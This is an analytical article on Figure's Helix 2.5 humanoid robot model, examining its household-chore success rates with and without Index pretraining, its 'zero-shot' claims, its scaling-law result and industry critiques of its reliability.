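Figure also posted about four hours of video, too little to show every trial at normal speed. In one demonstration, the robot took over five minutes to fold four towels. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would take more than seven hours.

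### Results with and without Index

To measure the effect of Index, Figure trained a second model with the same architecture, training settings and fine-tuning data, but no pretraining. Both models attempted each chore 140 times, an average of fewer than five times per home.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
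| Making a bed | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
| All chores (420 trials) | 35 (8%) | 237 (56%) |

PyTorchKR points out that Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9%, while its chart shows 8%. The counts work out to 8.3%, so the 9% figure makes the improvement look smaller. 爱范儿 reports an increase of 522%, based on the rise from 9% to 56%, but the counts give 577%.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. If all 420 trials were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about 5 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because trials in the same home share a bed, floor and lighting.

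A trial succeeds only if every item goes right, as with the 61 actions in the kitchen video, so the scoring makes the two models look further apart than they are on single items. The next table shows the per-item rates that the trial success rates imply if the items are independent, with 14 toys per trial and four items for the bed (two pillows and two sides of the comforter).

| Chore | Items | Per-item success without Index | Per-item success with Index |
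|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 4 | 54% | 89% |
| Tidying toys | 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Making a bed | 4 | 58% | 91% |

These are rough estimates, since one awkward sofa can make the robot fail with several toys in the same trial. They suggest that tidying toys had the lowest score because it involves so many items, not because toys are hard to pick up. To complete 90% of toy trials, the robot would have to succeed with about 99.3% of toys, which means failing about one-eighth as often per toy as it does now.

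### What "zero-shot" covers

Figure calls these results "zero-shot", a term for handling something without having trained on it. Here the term applies only to the homes and the particular toys, towels and bedding, because Figure had fine-tuned Helix 2.5 on each of the three chores with data from other places. This produced three checkpoints, one for each chore.

The chores also appear in the pretraining data, as Index contributors film themselves making beds and folding laundry. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index. In September, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of video a second, or 50,400 hours a day, and 1.90% of one day's video is about 960 hours. By comparison, Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of demonstrations in total. Even if Figure discards much of the video, Helix 2.5 may have learned from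 many hours of people making beds.

The check for familiar objects covered the fine-tuning data. PyTorchKR does not mention a similar check of Index, so a mass-produced toy from the test could also appear in an Index video. The objects were therefore not necessarily new to the pretrained model, though that would matter little for a household robot, which will often encounter popular products.

Zero-shot performance in this narrower sense is still valuable. Homes differ in bed height, floor space and fabrics, and a robot that needed new training data for each home would be expensive to deliver.

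### The comparison with Helix 02

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy for the same task, trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate with half as much task data, according to 腾讯科技 and 爱范儿. Neither outlet gives a percentage for Helix 02.

If "comparable" means close to Helix 2.5's 40% to 67%, Helix 02 failed in a third or more of its attempts even in a familiar place. The polished videos from earlier in the year would then be weaker evidence of reliability, since a model that completes a chore half the time needs only a few attempts to produce a good video.

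Figure summarizes the comparison as a twofold reduction in the cost of specifying a behavior and a thirtyfold increase in where the robot can work. The thirtyfold increase is in the number of homes, 30 instead of one. It does not measure how different those homes were, and testing the same model in 60 similar homes would have doubled it.

The comparison also does not isolate the reason for the improvement, because Helix 2.5 had different starting weights, different pretraining data and less task data, and Figure tested it in more places. The controlled comparison with and without Index is much better evidence that pretraining helped.

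### The three tiers in Helix 2.5

腾讯科技 and 智东西 describe Figure's announcement in detail, but neither mentions System 0, System 1 or System 2, so it is unclear whether Helix 2.5 keeps the three-tier design of Helix 02.

The switch to random weights most directly affects System 2 (S2), because S2 was the part of Helix that started as a pretrained VLM. The published description is consistent with Figure either keeping a slow S2 and training it from scratch on Index, or merging S2 with System 1 (S1).

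Figure probably kept System 0 (S0), the balance controller. The model without Index completed 35 trials, and a network trained from random weights on data about only three chores would be unlikely to keep a humanoid upright on its own. Figure trained Helix 02's S0 separately in simulation, so it could have run the same S0 beneath both models.

Both models shared the same design, whatever it was. If a 1 kHz balance controller prevented falls, it did so with and without Index, so both the 8% and 56% scores include its benefit. The difference between the scores measures the effect of pretraining. To measure the effect of the tiers, Figure would have to keep the Index pretraining and change the architecture.

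The published counts only separate successes from failures, so they don't show how many of the 183 failures were falls, missed grasps or wrongly ordered steps. That breakdown might have given some clue to which tier was at fault.

When a robot failed to grasp a comforter, it could step back, change its stance and try again, or walk around to the other side of the bed. This behavior is consistent with a policy that controls the arms and legs together, as S1 does in Helix 02. But Figure credits the recoveries to Index pretraining, and a system with separate walking and handling controllers could also recover this way.

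### A scaling law for prediction error

Figure also claims to have found the first scaling law for transferring human experience to a humanoid robot. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model improves as its data, size or computing power grows. AI companies use these laws to estimate what a larger training run will achieve before paying for it. 极客公园 notes that another robotics company, Generalist, claimed scaling laws for its GEN-0 model in 2025.

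Figure pretrained four models of the same size on one, two, four and eight times a base amount of Index data. It fine-tuned all four in the same way and measured how well they predicted the robot's next action in recordings they had not trained on. The error (loss) fell with each doubling of the data. Figure used the first three results to predict the fourth model's loss, and the prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in loss.

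The reports do not give Figure's formula, but a common one is:

L(D) = E + A / Dᵅ

L is the loss, D is the amount of data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A sets the size of the reducible part of the loss, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as data increases. Suppose E is 0.30, A is 0.10 and α is 0.3. The losses for one, two, four and eight units of data are then 0.400, 0.381, 0.366 and 0.354. The total change is 0.046, and an error of 0.54% of that change would be about 0.00025. Each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before, although it adds twice as much data.

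A formula like this has three unknown values, and three results are enough to determine them, so only the fourth result tests the formula. Figure's prediction was very accurate, but one successful prediction at eight times the base amount is limited evidence about what would happen at 100 times.

The law also predicts loss rather than how often the robot completes a chore. The reported success rates cover only a model without Index and one with it, so nobody outside Figure can tell whether success rises smoothly as Index grows. A small drop in loss could prevent many failures if the model gets better at predicting grasps, but very few if it only gets better at predicting how to walk across an empty floor. 腾讯科技 adds that Figure kept the model size fixed, so the result does not show that larger models would do better.

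To pursue the idea, Figure has nevertheless committed $3.5 billion to computing power from the cloud company Nscale, starting in the second half of 2027.

### Whether 56% counts as generalization

极客公园 reports that two people in the robotics industry quickly criticized the results. Tony Zhao, chief executive of Sunday Robotics and a core author of the robot-learning systems ACT and ALOHA, objected that the robot still fails nearly half the time. He wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. In a home with children, pets and breakable objects, an owner has to be able to leave the robot unsupervised.

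Zhao's company makes a competing home robot, Memo, and reports that its ACT-2 model successfully folded clothes in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's towel trials involved four towels and a basket. At 99.1% per garment, ACT-2 would fold four in a row 96% of the time, well above Helix 2.5's 62%, but the robots, fabrics and rooms were different. Zhao had also questioned why Figure showed Helix 02 handling only plastic dishes, and Adcock responded with a video of a robot handling glassware.

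Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder and former chief executive of the motion-control company Synapticon, welcomed Figure's decision to publish its success rates. But he argued that the rates prove that imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy demonstrations, does not generalize. By his definition, a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place. Because 44% of trials failed, he concluded that Helix 2.5 had not generalized at all.

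Ensslen's definition combines how well the robot does a chore with how much worse it does the chore in an unfamiliar place. A robot that makes beds correctly 67% of the time both in its training location and in a stranger's home has generalized well but is unreliable. If its success rate instead falls from 99% in the training location to 67% in the home, it has generalized poorly. A direct test of generalization would run the Helix 2.5 checkpoints in the places where Figure collected their fine-tuning data and compare the results with those from the 30 homes.

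The comparison with Helix 02 partly fills this gap. If Helix 02 did no better at its own training site than Helix 2.5 did in unfamiliar homes, new surroundings may not be the main cause of the failures. So on the available evidence, Zhao's criticism is stronger than Ensslen's. Helix 2.5 did three chores in new homes about as well as Helix 02 did them in a familiar one, but neither model was reliable enough to work unsupervised.

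Ensslen's argument is stronger if generalization includes new chores. Figure has not shown Helix 2.5 doing a chore it was not fine-tuned for, such as setting a table. 极客公园 suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6 has raised expectations here, because it can attempt a task it was not specifically trained for, learn from the result and adjust. A policy that imitates demonstrations may instead repeat a movement that has failed.

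Figure is more cautious in its post than Adcock is in some of his remarks. According to 腾讯科技, the company calls the results first evidence that a robot can learn whole-body skills from human experience and use them in new places, but says they do not solve the problem of general-purpose humanoids.

In November, Adcock responded to a related criticism from Elon Musk, who had said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged and gave the example of a robot that could not find an apple after someone moved its table. Five days after Musk's comment, Adcock posted a 41-second clip in which a Figure 03 picks up an apple, then finds it again after a person moves the table. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports this exchange and notes that nobody has independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations. The clip addresses Musk's example, but a single success is much weaker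 evidence than the 420 trials.

### Models announced since September

At a company meeting in early November, Adcock announced another model trained on Index and called it "baby AGI" (an early form of artificial general intelligence). Koetsier reports no name, test results or architecture for the model. Adcock also told the meeting that Figure had finished designing its next robot, the Figure 04, whose hand can track its fingertips to within millimeters. Better hands could help the robot handle towels and toys, but they would make it harder to tell whether a later improvement came from the model or the hardware.

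Modern Robotics & A.I. lists a model called Helix 3 among the developments to watch for, and it may be the model Adcock described in November. As of early December 2026, Figure had not announced any change to the three-tier design.

Adcock said in mid-November that he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he could not promise it. If success at each chore were independent of the others, a robot with Helix 2.5's success rates would have about a 17% chance of tidying the toys, folding the towels and making the bed in a single visit.
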